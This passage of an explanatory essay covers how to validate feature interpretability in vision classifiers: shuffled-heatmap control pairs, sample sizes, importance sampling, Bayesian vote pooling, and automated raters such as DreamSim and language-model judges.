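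8. Publish every vote, with an anonymous code for each worker, so that others can calculate agreement and try other rules.
9. Replace the water in the photographs, and in a second set replace an equal area of something else. Measure how each change affects the target model's answers, and report the result separately from the panel verdict.

If raters answer "same" for 95% of real panels and 30% of panels with shuffled heatmaps, the heatmaps clearly matter. If they answer "same" for 85% of the shuffled panels, most of the agreement comes from how people compose photos of ducks. Some of the "same" answers on shuffled panels will be correct, because on an open pond almost any patch near the bottom of the picture lies on water.

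The four bands contain very different numbers of images, so researchers should weight each band's result by its share of the class. Suppose the bands hold 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the class, and the red is off the water in 0%, 10%, 30% and 80% of their heatmaps. The plain average is 30%, but the true share across the class is about 50%.

A sensible voting rule would require at least nine of ten raters to answer "same". If each rater wrongly answers "same" two times out of three, independently of the others, an inconsistent feature passes only about 10% of the time, compared with 79% under a majority of five. A consistent feature that each rater recognises 95% of the time still passes about 91% of the time. At ten cents an answer, having ten raters judge three real comparisons and three shuffled ones would cost $6 per feature.

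Publishing the votes has a good precedent. Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 anonymised responses from their nine-model study, each with the choice, a confidence score and a reaction time. Other researchers then used those responses to build and check automated raters.

### How many control pairs?

To estimate the false-"same" rate f to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

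n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) ÷ 0.10²

control pairs. That is 96 pairs if f is 50%, 62 if it is 20% or 80%, and 35 if it is 10% or 90%. Nobody knows f in advance, so it makes sense to plan for about 100.

The number of votes doesn't change this much, because ten votes on one pair give a better verdict on that pair but still test only one pair. The drake class's five top features make only ten pairs, or nine if the pair of water features is excluded, so researchers would have to pool control pairs from many classes to reach 100. Pooling gives an average error rate for the raters, which may be too low or too high for feature 925. If many pairs share features or classes, 100 pairs may carry only as much information as 50, so it would be safer to collect 200.

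With f in hand, researchers can correct the validation rate v for wrongly passed features:

c = (v − f) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose v is 95% and the verdict is "same" for 20 of 100 control pairs. The Wilson interval for f is 13% to 29%, which puts the share of consistent features, c, between 93% and 94%. If the verdict is "same" for 80 of the 100, the interval is 71% to 87%, and c could be from 62% to 83%. So ten points of precision is enough only when raters are good at spotting differences. Even 400 pairs would only narrow the second range to about 70–79%.

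### Choosing which images to rate

The protocol draws equally from each band, but researchers can choose images more efficiently. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; also circulated as *Beyond Top Activations*) measures how well a short description such as "lizard" fits a unit over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Workers see 15 images at a time and tick those that contain the described thing. The score is the correlation between the ticks and the unit's activation.

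Having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for rare things. If one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, 90 random images will contain none 91% of the time.

Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which means drawing the informative images more often and then correcting for it. They first get a rough guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The chance of drawing an image is proportional to

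|activation × SigLIP score + 0.001|

with both quantities measured in standard deviations from their average. Images that activate the unit strongly and seem to contain a lizard come up most often, and the small constant gives every other image some chance. Each answer is then weighted by how much the sampling favoured its image, so an image that was 30 times as likely to be drawn counts for a thirtieth as much. This reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about 30 times fewer images. Sampling by activation alone also helped, though less.

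The weighting is essential. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by three of the same four researchers, tests 18 ways of scoring a description by corrupting labels known to be correct. One test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The other doubles the number of positive labels by adding false ones at random, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve.

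Most crowd studies measure the share of a unit's top images that contain the described concept. This score did not fall for any unit when the description became too broad. In the paper's example, a unit responds to dogs and cats, and "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet". Mixing top images with random ones, without weighting, didn't fix this. Correlation calculated that way fell for only about 60% of units in the same test, compared with more than 99% when the images were a fair sample.

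Paired panels have a similar weakness. Pictures of ducks on grass could distinguish "water" from "whatever surrounds the bird", but most of them rank too low to appear.

### Combining noisy votes

Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how often workers are wrong. Nine people labelled each of 300 images for five units with unambiguous descriptions, and 13% of the answers contradicted the correct labels. At that error rate, most of the images workers tick for a rare concept would be wrong. If ten of 1,000 images contain a lizard, workers would tick about nine of those ten and 129 of the others, so about 94% of the ticks would be wrong.

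Their remedy is Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior estimate of how likely the thing is to be there. With a 13% error rate, each tick multiplies the odds by 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or about 6.7, and each missing tick divides them by the same amount. Two ticks out of two raise a 1% prior to only 31%, but they raise a 90% prior from SigLIP to 99.8%. One tick out of two leaves either prior unchanged. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth, but the result then depends partly on SigLIP, and entirely on SigLIP when two raters disagree.

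For paired panels, the same arithmetic can make a three-to-two majority count as evidence against consistency. Suppose each rater answers "same" for 95% of panels that match and, according to control pairs, for 30% of panels that don't. Four "same" votes out of five then favour consistency by about 7 to 1, but three out of five count against it by about 6 to 1, because two objections are very unlikely if the panels match. A majority rule would still pass the feature. These odds are probably too extreme because they assume that raters err independently, but they show why a bare majority is weak support.

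Using both methods, Oikarinen and colleagues spent $720 to test 1,000 descriptions, with two raters and 90 images for each. They estimate that random sampling and simpler voting would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. They compared five ways of generating descriptions on 100 random units in each of two networks. The best, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only 0.19, and the two based on large language models averaged at most 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language-model methods did badly because they describe only the most activating images. Linear Explanations also came first when the votes were combined without SigLIP's guesses, which could have favored it because it uses SigLIP's labels.

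The ResNet-50 units in this study are neural features in the sense used here, although they come from an ordinary network rather than a robust one. The correlation of about 0.2 is compatible with the 95% validation rate, because a feature can mark water in its top 260 drake images and still respond to many other things across ImageNet. Rater errors also lower the correlation, as do yes-or-no labels, which can't match the strength of a response. Still, the low correlation is a reason to doubt that we know what a feature responds to just because it has been "validated".

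### Letting image similarity answer

The first automated raters for vision models replaced the person in the forced-choice test with a measure of image similarity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a pretrained network. For each new photograph, the program finds the most similar of the unit's nine top images, then picks the photograph with the closer match.

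They compared the program's choices with people's for units in four layers of a ResNet-50. They measured agreement by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.71 in the earlier layers but was lower in the later ones, including the last, where neural features come from. When they made the photographs less extreme, the program's accuracy fell, as people's does.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, did much better with DreamSim, a newer similarity measure whose developers tuned it on human judgements of which images look alike. For each new photograph q they calculate

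Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong reference images − average similarity to the weak ones

The probability of a right answer is then a smooth function of the difference between Δ for the strong photograph and Δ for the weak one. The average of this probability over 20 such trials is the unit's machine interpretability score. The method has one adjustable constant, which was set using 5% of the units that people had already rated.

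They checked three similarity measures against the human results for the 767 units of the nine-model study:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, single units | Correlation with people, averages per model |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Averaging over a model's units hides errors about single units, which is why all three look nearly perfect in the last column. A correlation between model averages is therefore poor evidence that an automated rater can judge one feature. For single units, a correlation of 0.80 is about as high as these data could show. Only about 30 people rated each unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82.

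They also used the score to predict how people would do on new units. For GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people take the test on them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones, and the score's correlation with their performance was 0.85. Using only the extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, so this doesn't show that the score works better on new units.

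They then used the method to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, and estimate that using human raters would have cost over a billion dollars. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5).

The most revealing failure involves an untrained ResNet-50, whose units scored above chance, apparently because many of them respond to colour. A person or a program can easily predict how a unit that responds to blue will behave, even in a network that can't classify anything. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first round of training, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving.

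None of these figures is for paired panels. DreamSim compares whole photographs, so it would score two sets of drakes as similar regardless of where the heatmaps were red. Researchers could crop the pictures to the red regions, but they would need control pairs to find out whether DreamSim then detects a shift from the duck's breast to the water below.

### Language models as judges

Researchers who study language models automated their ratings earlier. In the usual process, described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, one language model writes a description of a feature from examples, another tries to predict the feature's behaviour from that description, and the scores are combined. In the version OpenAI introduced in 2023, GPT-4 predicted the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). A later system, Delphi, cut the cost about 150-fold by using open models and the easier question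 of whether a given text activates the feature at all.

People would struggle to match a model's speed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) collected about 280,000 judgements on 400 neurons, using 4,399 requests with about 64 questions each. With eight requests running at once and a typical reply time of 1.15 seconds, that takes roughly ten minutes. The paper is about structural shortcuts in the evaluation data that can replace reading the explanation. A simple check is to swap the descriptions between features, as the shuffled panels swap heatmaps between photographs. If the scores barely drop, they don't measure how well the descriptions fit the features.

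For vision, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turned images into captions and had a language model use them to describe sparse autoencoder features and predict their activations. It reports that the model's scores correlated with people's and were higher on both tasks, but the comparison covered two features and 14 images. With 14 points, even a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from 0.1 to 0.86. Captions are also a doubtful substitute for heatmaps, because a caption like "a duck on a pond" leaves out which part of the image the heatmap highlighted.

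*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* computes one score for whether a feature's examples have several meanings and another for how clear their common theme is, both from numerical representations of the images. These scores are closer to the paired-panel question than a forced choice is, because they concern whether the examples belong together.

### Why imitating people keeps their blind spot

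Researchers validate most of these automated raters by checking how well they match people. A rater that matches people perfectly also repeats their mistakes. Suppose people pass 80% of the control pairs in which the red moves from one part of the duck to another. An automated rater that correctly fails those pairs will score worse on agreement than one that passes them.

A model rater that perfectly reproduced people's verdicts would also add no information about the classifier, because those verdicts depend only on the photographs and heatmaps shown. Given the same ones for the sea cucumber feature, it would return the same verdict whichever classifier was being studied.

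*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) concluded from psychophysical experiments that machine-based metrics don't represent what matters for human interpretability. The machine interpretability score seems to contradict this, but unlike many older metrics, it was designed to imitate a human task. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimising a model for their score might produce one that scores very well but remains obscure.

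Language models can also be used in ways that don't imitate raters. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers give a vision-language model an empty image, switch on one feature in its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. If it describes water, the description can't be a response to something else in the image, such as a duck, because the image is empty. This is evidence about how the feature affects that model's descriptions, but it doesn't show whether a separate classifier uses water to recognise drakes. Someone also still has to judge whether the description is right.

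Automated raters are probably most useful for coverage. People saw 15 heatmaps of each feature, but a program could compare all 260 and flag the ones that look out of place. People would then rate the flagged heatmaps, the control pairs, and a random sample of the heatmaps the program accepted. The random sample is needed to estimate how many bad heatmaps the program misses.
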